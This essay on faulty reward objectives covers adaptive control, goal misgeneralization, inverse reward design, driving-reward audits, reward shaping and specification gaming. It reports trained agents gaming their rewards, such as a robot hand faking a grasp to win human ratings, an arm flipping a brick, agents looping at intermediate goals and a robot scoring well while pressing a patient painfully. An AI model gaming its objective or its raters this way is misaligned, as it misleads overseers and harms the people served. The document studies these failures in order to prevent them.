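If the designer scores only the worst tenth of runs, the controller learns to use the fan, which raises the average loss by 100 units a run. Learning is also slower because the other nine-tenths of runs no longer contribute directly to the score. If training contains no leaks, leaving the fan off still produces no loss, even in the worst tenth of runs. A tail-risk objective gives more weight to bad outcomes in the data or the simulator, but it cannot add outcomes that are missing from them.

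### Inputs that always move together

Long training does not help if two factors have separate effects but never vary independently. Control engineers have studied this problem in adaptive control, which *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) describes as combining stability with the estimation of unknown parameters while the system runs.

Suppose the office has two ventilation fans that always turn at the same speed. The true airflow is 3 times the speed of the first fan plus 1 times the speed of the second. The controller doesn't know these coefficients and starts from (0, 0). After each measurement, it adjusts each coefficient by the prediction error times that fan's speed times a small step size. Because the speeds are equal, both coefficients always change by the same amount. They stop at (2, 2), where the prediction is right:

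- Both fans forward, (1, 1): true airflow 3 + 1 = 4, predicted 2 + 2 = 4
- Second fan reversed, (1, −1): true airflow 3 − 1 = 2, predicted 2 − 2 = 0

The controller has learned only the sum of the coefficients. If it had started from (2, 0), it would have reached the true values, (3, 1), by luck. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves a general version of this result for one class of nonlinear systems and one learning rule. The theorem splits the coefficient error into an excited part, which the inputs carry information about, and an unexcited part. The excited part shrinks exponentially to zero, while the unexcited part does not change. In the example, the remaining error is (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1), all of it unexcited. According to the paper, this part has no effect on stability or control performance over the period in question, so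 an engineer watching the airflow would see no sign of it.

*Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* describes the same situation through the shape of the accumulated prediction loss. After n measurements at speed 1, the squared error for coefficients a and b adds up to n(4 − a − b)². This loss forms a valley whose floor is the line a + b = 4, and more measurements at speed 1 steepen the sides but leave the floor flat. Persistent excitation is the classical condition that rules out flat directions. It requires the inputs to vary enough, over every time window of some fixed length, that the loss curves upward in every direction.

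*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains that with persistent excitation, the parameter estimates converge to the true values, and if the excitation is strong enough relative to disturbances, the system is robust to them. Without it, the estimates do not converge, and disturbances can cause bursting, in which the system suddenly makes large tracking errors. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) warns that persistent excitation is hard to guarantee in real applications, and that the parameters may drift without it. Raising the learning rate does not help in that case.

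A controller may not need the true values, though. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes the strong guarantees that many adaptive controllers have on regulation and tracking without persistent excitation as a notable achievement of the field. If the two fans will always run together, the controller needs only the sum of their coefficients, which is 4. The sum is not enough when someone uses the learned model for a task that needs each coefficient separately.

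Engineers can stop drift by confining the estimates to a permitted range or pulling them back towards a fixed value, but neither method makes the estimates correct. Methods that store past measurements do better if the inputs have differed at least once. A stored measurement at (1, −1), with an airflow of 2, is enough to determine the correct values when combined with one at (1, 1). The controller can also create such a measurement by reversing a fan, though this worsens ventilation for a while. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* compares this to exploration in reinforcement learning, where an action that does badly now may improve later decisions.

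### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, may not be a good illustration of this theory. On 15 November 1967, the third of the three aircraft, X-15-3, broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

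Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the MH-96, the adaptive controller on the X-15-3, adjusted its gain, meaning how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. It lowered the gain when its output began to oscillate at frequencies where instability was likely, and raised it otherwise. This kept the gain about as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft without the MH-96.

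About a minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system, according to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Three minutes later the aircraft was in a spin. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and the MH-96 then drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after these oscillations started.

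Barshi and colleagues conclude that oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that the oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. They list the system's known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain as a contributing factor. The causes they name are that management did not require environmental testing of the experimental equipment, and that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted the pilot to the malfunctions. They believe the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission in time. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss of control to electrical, flight control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions.

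Dydek and colleagues reproduced much of the sequence in a simulation by assuming that the disturbance made one control surface 80% less effective. The aircraft's behaviour then no longer matched the model used to design the controller, and changing the gain could not compensate. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. That is a broad claim to base on a reconstruction with an assumed fault, and the simulation also failed to reproduce the recovery from the spin.

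The accident shows that an adaptive controller can contribute to a disaster in conditions it wasn't designed for. It isn't evidence of the problem in the two-fan example, because Barshi and colleagues do not list poor excitation among the causes, and the MH-96's rule for adjusting its gain differs from the coefficient estimation in that example.

### Faulty objective or failed training

The controller leaves the extractor fan off whether the objective deducts 0.02 or 0.005 units for each hour the fan runs. At the higher penalty, the objective rewards leaving it off, but at the lower one the fan should run, so the controller is failing to maximise its objective. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives a small case in which one can distinguish exactly between behaviour the objective rewards and a failure to maximise it.

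The controller moves around a grid of 25 cells. Reaching the goal takes at least eight steps and earns a reward of 10, and each other step carries a penalty of 0.1. A pit is four steps away, and entering it ends the run, normally with a penalty of 10. Jueng replaced that penalty with a reward, first of 5 and then of 20, and trained a controller with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. With either reward, the trained controller entered the pit for all ten random seeds.

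Because the grid is so small, a computer can also work out the best policy exactly. With a discount factor of 0.95, the route to the goal is worth

0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38,

and a pit with reward R is worth 0.95³ × R − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²). The pit is the better choice only if R exceeds 7.774. A reward of 5 makes it worth about 4.0, so the controller should still have gone to the goal. It had kept falling into the nearby pit, which ended each run before it could discover anything better. A reward of 20 makes the pit worth 16.86, and the controller was right to seek it under the reward as written.

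Jueng calls the first case an exploration failure and the second genuine misspecification, and admits to mistaking the first for reward hacking initially. Better exploration could fix only the first. But the reward of 5 also contributed to that failure, since with the original penalty the same algorithm learned to reach the goal at every exploration rate in the study. Changing a reward can therefore change which policy training finds, even if the best policy stays the same.

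Nobody can compute the best policy for a large system, but engineers can often compare the trained controller with other known policies. If any of them scores higher on the written objective, training fell short. A hand-written route to the goal would have scored higher here. Failing to find a better policy doesn't show that training succeeded, because the engineers may have overlooked the same option as the controller.

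### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A third kind of failure can occur even when the reward is right and the controller scores well on it throughout training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a controller on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

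In goal misgeneralisation, a controller keeps its abilities in a new setting but behaves as if it were maximising a different reward. Unlike a controller that hacks its reward, the CoinRun controller scores badly on the written reward whenever it misses the coin, so making the reward more accurate would not help.

As with the two fans, training doesn't determine the separate values of the coin and the end of the level. If reaching the coin is worth a and reaching the end is worth b, training establishes only that a + b = 10. The true values are (10, 0), but (0, 10) fits every training level equally well. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward from observed behaviour, where several rewards often fit. The starting coefficients determined which solution the fan controller reached. In a neural network, the solution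 depends on which features the network learns most easily with its training method.

That choice can be hard to predict. In another game, the researchers trained a controller to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Another controller earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the controller went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

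Parts of the same controller can be inconsistent with each other. The CoinRun controller had a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which learns from those estimates and chooses the moves. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of a level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. "Run to the right" describes the actor's behaviour better than "reach the wall", though the reward specified neither.

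Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the controller to find them anywhere. But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained a controller to find cheese in one corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until they spread the cheese over quite a large area. They also point out that all these games already generated thousands of different levels, but this variety didn't prevent the failure unless some levels separated the coin from the end.

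The controllers never encountered the changed levels before the test, except where the researchers varied the position of the coin or the cheese in training. An adaptive controller that still received the coin's reward might correct itself, but only after touching some coins away from the end of the level, and it could do harm in the meantime. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a controller that learned to seek the coin by continuing to train on the changed levels without any reward information from them.

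### The written reward as evidence

All these remedies require someone to foresee the missing situation. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) study how an agent could act sensibly in situations nobody foresaw. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava. The reward includes no penalty for lava because the engineer never thought of it, so a robot that optimizes the reward exactly as written may drive straight in.

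Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, and the evidence is only as good as the setting the designer had in mind. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass or lava cells on a route, with unknown weights w. The method then has four steps:

1. Work out how the robot would behave in the training setting if it followed the written reward, and record the average features of that behaviour, φ̃.
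2. Assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training setting. If the true weights are w, the probability of this written reward is then proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where β is higher for a more reliable designer.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible w, proportional to P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w). P(w) is the probability before seeing the written reward. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ̃) over all the rewards the designer might have written, so that weights do not gain merely by making every kind of behaviour look good.
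4. Draw a sample of likely weights and choose the route whose value is highest under the least favourable of them.

The training setting contains no lava, so φ̃ has no lava in it, whatever the written reward. The weight on lava therefore cancels out, and the written reward gives no information about it. Suppose lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, each step is worth −1, and crossing one cell of lava saves four steps. The shortcut is then worth −6, +4 or +14 compared with going around. Its average is +4, so a robot that maximises expected reward would still cross. The robot goes around only because, in the method's last step, it plans for the worst of the three values. Uncertainty about the reward makes a controller cautious only if its planning rule uses that uncertainty.

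The worst case also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can change the choice of route. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got the best results by measuring each route against average behaviour in training. Taking the worst set of weights separately for each step also worked better than taking one for the whole route. A small sample is likely to include a set of weights that penalises lava, but less likely to include one that captures the worst case for every terrain at once.

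The main test used training maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps with 5% lava, and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. In the easier version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. In the harder one, it had only 50 raw measurements per cell, and the designer had fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and the target. The cautious robot avoided lava in both versions. Both it and a robot that took the written reward literally did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with a weighted sum of the raw measurements, and the labels are not a linear function of those measurements. In another test, the robot had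 two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot went to the real target, on which both sensors agreed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. The method also requires the computer to solve a planning problem repeatedly, and it works only if some weighted sum of the available features comes close to the true reward. Its model of the designer assumes independent errors, but real designers may repeat the same kind of mistake.

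The assumption in the second step matters most for the office. If the fresh air supply was always open in the designer's simulator, closing it is a new situation, like the lava, and a cautious controller would leave it open. If the simulator allowed the controller to close the supply, the written reward led it to do so in training, and the method would treat this as evidence that the designer approves. Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer never considered, but it can reinforce an omission that already caused harm in training.

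*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that the written reward leads to approximately optimal behaviour in the training setting. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes caution as a preference for actions whose reward varies little across the likely weights, and lists several ways to plan cautiously, including planning for the worst case in each state or over a whole route. Liu and colleagues use a related method, training against the worst reward correlated with the proxy, but they judge which rewards are plausible by that correlation rather than by a model of the designer.

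Singha's method discounts uncertain rewards instead of planning for the worst one. It trains several estimates of each action's value from different starting points, and lowers the action's score when the estimates differ or simulated human annotators disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in small grid-based tests. The method assumes that the reward tends to be most wrong where uncertainty is highest. That assumption may fail for the carbon monoxide leak, because estimates trained on the same 10,000 hours without a leak would probably all treat the fan as a waste of energy.

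## Checking an objective before training

Cautious planning limits the damage a faulty reward does once the controller is running. A designer can catch some faults before training by imagining a few runs and calculating the return for each by hand. Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
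|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving as well as for outcomes |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two runs the opposite way from nearly everyone |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | Trained controllers show a bad habit that raises their return |
| Missing attributes | Something people care about has no effect on the reward |
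| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until training went well |
| Incomplete description | The reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions are not stated |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing any of the other four means the reward needs a closer look. The loophole check requires a trained controller because it compares the return of an observed run with the return of the same run without the bad habit.

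### Crashing or staying parked

People find it hard to score a drive consistently but easy to say which of two drives was better, so the preference check relies on comparisons. The designer picks two runs that nearly everyone would rank the same way, then calculates whether the preferred run gets the higher reward. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space.

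They studied ten of the 19 publications in detail and could score the rewards of nine on this test. (In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible.) Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, can score a crash higher than staying parked. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and deducts 2 if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 if it is wrecked. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h in the wrong lane scores about 501 (500 + 3 − 2), while a parked car scores 0. Another reward deducts 0.1 per time step to discourage delay and 10 for a collision. A car that stays parked for the full 500 steps loses 50, which is more than it would lose by crashing at once.

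One of the seven rewards comes from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads. Without it, the count is six out of eight. All nine rewards rank a successful drive above both crashing and staying put, so a controller that can drive safely has no reason to crash. The wrong order of those two matters when success is uncertain, as in thick fog, and the controller must choose between setting off and staying put.

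### How much risk a reward accepts

The next check asks how likely success must be before the reward favours setting off. Suppose a crash returns −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. If a trip succeeds with probability p, its expected return is 10p − 10(1 − p). The indifference point is the p at which driving and parking come out equal:

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

−5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), so p = 0.25.

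Under this reward, driving beats parking as long as more than one trip in four succeeds. Rearranging the equation makes the trade easier to see:

p ÷ (1 − p) = [G(idle) − G(crash)] ÷ [G(success) − G(idle)].

The left side is the number of successful trips per crash. The right side is the loss from a crash, compared with parking, divided by the gain from a success. Here the right side is 5 ÷ 15, or one success for every three crashes. If each trip is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, at that ratio the car covers 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per crash.

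Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the two rewards that had passed the preference check. The first, for crossing intersections, gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting and 0.8 for success. That works out at about five successes per crash, and since the crossing is only about 20 metres long, it accepts a crash every 110 metres. The second accepts one every 1.02 km. (The printed working for the second gives the crash a return of −516, which leaves out the penalty for speed. The final figure matches the correct return, about −2,342.)

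For comparison, they estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. A controller that crashed 2,000 times as often would be acceptable under even the more cautious of the two rewards, and none of the nine required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The comparison is rough because it multiplies the ordinary crash rate for that age group by 37 and assumes trip lengths for several rewards, but better estimates are unlikely to close such a wide gap.

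A reward that matched the teenager would need a very large crash penalty. The estimate implies about 2,000 km per crash, so in the example with 1 km trips, the return from a crash would have to fall from −10 to about −30,000. One objection is that an untrained controller crashes constantly, so with such a penalty it may correctly learn that driving is too dangerous, stop moving, and never gain the experience it needs to improve.

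Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the controller improves. A penalty lenient enough to keep a controller moving early in training becomes too lenient later, so they think the leniency belongs in a temporary training aid and the true reward should stay fixed. The reply is sensible, but they leave it to future work to show that such training succeeds.

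They also suggest choosing the penalty by expressing every attribute in money, though someone would still have to assign a dollar value to frightening a passenger. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip were worth $10 to everyone concerned (an invented figure), the formula would require 1.16 million successful trips for each fatal crash.

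The audit covers research published up to 2020, much of it done in simulators. A company with cars on public roads may use a different reward or none, and may impose separate limits on the car. The results are therefore evidence of how researchers wrote rewards at the time, but they are not direct evidence of how any deployed car drives.

### Missing and overlapping attributes

A designer can find missing attributes by listing the outcomes that matter and the people they matter to, then checking whether the reward includes each one. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Official measures cover much less. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the average distance driven before the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes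 over. This measure covers only distance and one kind of undesirable event.

A missing attribute can be harder to write down than to notice. An obvious measure of progress is the share of the route completed. By this measure, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway averages 50%, the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would much rather use the second taxi, since a passenger left halfway may be worse off than one who never set out.

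Overlapping terms distort the balance in the other direction, by giving an outcome too much weight. If a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, it penalizes collision damage to the car twice. The designer can't just remove either penalty, because the first also covers injuries and the second also covers wear from rough driving, but can instead exclude the car's repairs from the collision penalty.

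### Reward shaping

Most of the value of a drive comes at the end, when the passenger arrives, so a learner gets little feedback along the way. Designers often add rewards for behaviour that usually helps, which is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used it, and thought two more arguably did. The added rewards were for overtaking, keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Such rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour in particular cases, such as when the car should change lanes to get away from an erratic driver.

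Some shaping is provably safe. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add hints without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the controller moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. When the additions are summed over a run with the usual discounting, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, except at the start and the end. If the potential is zero once a run has ended, the total is −Φ(start). No policy can change that, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

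Suppose a car makes a 3 km trip with γ = 1, and the potential is the number of kilometres of progress so far. The car gains 1 for each kilometre towards the destination and loses 1 for each kilometre back. When the run ends, the potential drops to zero and the car loses the shaping reward it has accumulated, which is 1.5 after a crash halfway and 3 on arrival. The shaping adds up to zero in both cases, so only the true reward determines which run is better. The learner still gets immediate feedback during the drive on whether it is going the right way. The CARLA reward also gives credit for each metre of progress, but a car that crashes keeps that credit.

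Potential-based shaping requires the designer to write the true reward separately from the hints. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the shaped rewards in detail, and none of the eight publications explained this separation or discussed any guarantee of safety. Only two acknowledged using reward shaping. One of these, the racing study, reported that its cars took poor lines because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

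Unsafe shaping can be hard to notice because it often speeds up learning. The designer sees the controller improve faster and may not realise that the best policy under the new reward is worse than the best policy under the old one.

### Means treated as ends

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) recall a 1998 study in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for moving closer to its goal, learned to circle the goal indefinitely. They find that in some environments, even a tiny reward for a useful intermediate step is enough to do serious harm.

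The example has three states. A controller in the common state earns 0 and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches the means, where it earns −1. It can stay there for another −1 or move to the end, which earns a large reward M and returns it to the common state. Suppose M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then averages 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, the most any policy can earn.

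Now suppose the designer gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1, knowing that it leads to the end. A full cycle earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. The controller therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, any reward above 0.99 for the means has the same effect, although 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the end.

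The general theorem concerns proxies that mix reward with value. The value V(s) of a state is roughly the reward the best policy can expect from that state on, compared with its long-run average. The proxy is equivalent to (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward and β measures how far the designer has confused reward with value. For any fixed β above zero, the controller ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave.

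The value function V would be safe to use as a shaping potential. When a controller waits in a state that is only a means to its goal, s′ and s are the same, so with no discounting V(s′) − V(s) is zero and waiting earns no bonus. The harm comes from rewarding the controller for being in a high-value state, rather than only for the change in value between states.

Rewards learned from human choices can contain the same mistake. If someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may conclude that she likes the taste, and serve more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream. Common methods of reward learning assume that people compare clips of behaviour by the reward within each clip, but people also consider where each clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people do this, the reward learned from single-step clips and unlimited data can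 equal the value function plus a constant. They cite a controller trained on a learned reward in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

The theorem about small β applies only to the three-state example, and its authors expect real learned rewards to be messier than their formula. They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some state with high value but poor reward is easy to stay in. A designer can check for both before training.

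### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the author teams in the driving audit described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum, trained a controller, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied with the result. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they found no blatant loopholes, since the designers would have noticed and removed them. But the final reward may work only with the algorithm and length of training that the designer used. Knox and colleagues accept tuning for a separate shaping reward, or when the designer learns something new about what the task requires from a controller's behaviour.

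In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then built a small test called Hungry Thirsty, in which a controller moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The controller can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

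A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers ranked 5,196 such rewards by how well the controllers trained on them did on the true objective. They used a six-by-six grid when they varied the algorithm. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old. Some of the best rewards in one setting were among the worst in another.

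They also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and to train the best controller they could. Of these, 68% overfitted the reward to the algorithm and settings they had chosen, and 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy did not perform the task.

The experts had tended to rate how good each situation was, but a learner adds the ratings up over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty. Each number looks reasonable, but together they can favor a controller that never eats. If food and water are six steps apart, a controller that eats might spend ten steps fed, seven hungry and thirsty while it walks to the water and drinks, and six hungry but not thirsty while it walks back. Its total is 10 − 7 + 3 = 6 over 23 steps, or about 0.26 per step. A controller that stays by the water, drinks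 whenever it gets thirsty and never eats averages about 0.36.

Booth and colleagues found that experts do not write rewards as exact specifications, and they see this as support for inverse reward design. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method depends on the written reward working in the setting the designer had in mind. For about half of the experts, the policy that was optimal under their reward failed even in that setting.

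Language models now do much of this tuning. They write a reward as code, read a report on the controller it produced, and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots, then tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. It also examined whether controllers that scored well on the benchmarks' own rewards behaved well. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the available reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop facing backwards or rock in place scored about as well.

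In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The only two raters had also written the study, but this ranking is clearly wrong even without more raters. The benchmark rewards would have failed the preference check that Knox and colleagues proposed five years earlier.

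### Preferences over imagined runs

Checking rewards by hand works for a few runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, calculated over every pair in a set of runs. Leaving ties aside, it is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way minus the number they rank in opposite ways, all divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. For the three drives above, people rank success first, parking second and the crash last. A reward that ranks the crash above parking but keeps success first agrees with people on two pairs and disagrees on one, so it scores (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33.

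*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses this coefficient to evaluate EARS, a method that produces a reward without training a controller or running a simulator. In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from the task, keep the objectives that can be measured from the controller's observations, and write each as a short program called a feature. They also estimate the range of totals each feature might reach over a run.

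The second stage finds the weights. EARS makes up runs by drawing a total for each feature from its range, then has people choose between two that differ in at most two features. In the office, one imagined winter might have 100 hours of stale air and another none, but with 400 more units of energy. If the occupants choose the second, avoiding an hour of stale air must be worth more than 4 units to them. If they would rather have the 100 hours than use 1,500 more units, it must be worth less than 15. EARS picks the next question by finding where the weights that still fit the answers give the most divided predictions, so it might use 900 units. When answers may contain mistakes, it uses a statistical model in which people usually, but not always, choose the run with the higher return.

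The researchers tested EARS on the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulators, with two different true rewards for each. As an alternative, they asked a language model to write the reward directly, giving it no description of the objective, a description that a careful person might write, or a very detailed one based on the code of the true reward, including the exact trade-offs. On the insulin reward that prioritises health, the three versions scored 0.16, 0.27 and 0.21, differences well within the margin of error. In each simulator, even the most detailed prompt failed on at least one of the two rewards. The description did help when the traffic objective was simply average speed, raising the score from 0.67 to a perfect 1.00.

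When EARS had a language model answer the preference questions using the same detailed description, the score on the health-based insulin reward rose from 0.21 to 0.84. On the traffic reward that also includes safe distances, the score rose only from 0.17 to 0.20, so neither method produced a usable reward there. When the answers came from the true reward, with some simulated mistakes, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic and 0.74 and 0.71 on insulin. These last scores may be too high, because the researchers translated the true reward into judgements of imagined runs by fitting it to the same 500 runs they later used for the test.

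No human has yet answered the questions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not know whether people can judge imagined runs that may be physically impossible. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead a designer if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

The coefficient also weighs every pair equally, so it can stay high, as a correlation can, even when the reward favours a rare disaster. If a reward ranked 499 of 500 runs perfectly but put the most catastrophic one at the top, it would get only 499 of the 124,750 pairs wrong and still score 0.992. The test runs in the EARS study came from controllers trained on the true reward, so they are unlikely to include the strange behaviour that a faulty reward encourages. A high coefficient is good evidence that a reward ranks ordinary runs well, but the designer needs to check the top of the ranking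 separately.

### Attributes nobody thought of

All of these methods depend on somebody choosing what to compare. A designer who has never thought about air will compare warm offices with cold ones and find nothing wrong. EARS has the same limit in its second stage, because an imagined run is only a list of feature totals, and its questions can't cover air if no feature measures it.

The dialogue in the first stage might bring up air quality, since a language model is trained on text about many more buildings than the designer has worked on. But the procedure then drops any objective that the controller's observations cannot measure, so in an office without an air sensor, EARS could identify air quality as missing and still discard it. A designer would benefit from keeping the list of discarded objectives, which shows where to add a sensor or a limit.

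People can also object to an outcome that nobody named in advance, if they see it. A designer can look for an omitted attribute by finding pairs of runs with nearly equal returns and asking the people affected whether they care which one they get. Two office days with the same energy use and temperature may earn the same reward even though the occupants strongly prefer one of them, and their reason for preferring it is the attribute the objective omits.

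*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method in which a computer searches for test environments likely to expose flaws in a driving reward, then lets the designer revise it. This worked better than choosing environments at random or picking those that looked difficult. In one useful test, the reward led the car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. The designer in the experiments was a simulation that already knew the true reward, so the results show that the search can expose a bad reward in an unexpected environment, but not whether a person would recognise an attribute they had never considered.

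Human judgment is also limited by what people can perceive. In the 2026 study of simulated robots, human ratings of whether a controller had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks that involved assisting a patient. A video of a robot scratching an arm does not show how hard it is pressing. Office occupants comparing two days would report a headache from stale air, but they might call a day with a slight carbon monoxide leak just as good as one without, because the gas has no smell.

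## Failures seen in games, recommenders and language models

Many faults in an objective are found only after training, when someone watches the controller and notices something odd. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of such cases in 2018 with 30 entries. The list had grown to about 60 by the time *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reviewed their causes.

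### What a catalogue can show

The cases differ widely, but in each one the system earned a high score for the wrong behaviour. A simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked only because of a bug in the simulator. A robot hand trained on human ratings earned good ones by appearing to grasp a ball without actually doing so.

In another case, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Part of its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the arm turned the brick upside down and left it where it was. A reader of DeepMind's repost of the article asked why the arm hadn't placed the upturned brick on top of the blue one, which would have raised the face further. A co-author replied that the reward was a fixed amount for grasping the brick with that face more than 3 cm up, so extra height earned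 nothing. If the reward had grown with height, an arm that left the brick on the table would have failed to maximise it. Under the actual reward, flipping the brick was the easiest way to collect that part of the score. A one-line entry in a catalogue can be too short to show whether the objective was faulty or the training was poor.

The list shows that the failure takes many forms and occurs under very different training methods. It is hard to believe that a designer could have closed all 60 loopholes in advance, even though each one looks easy to close in hindsight.

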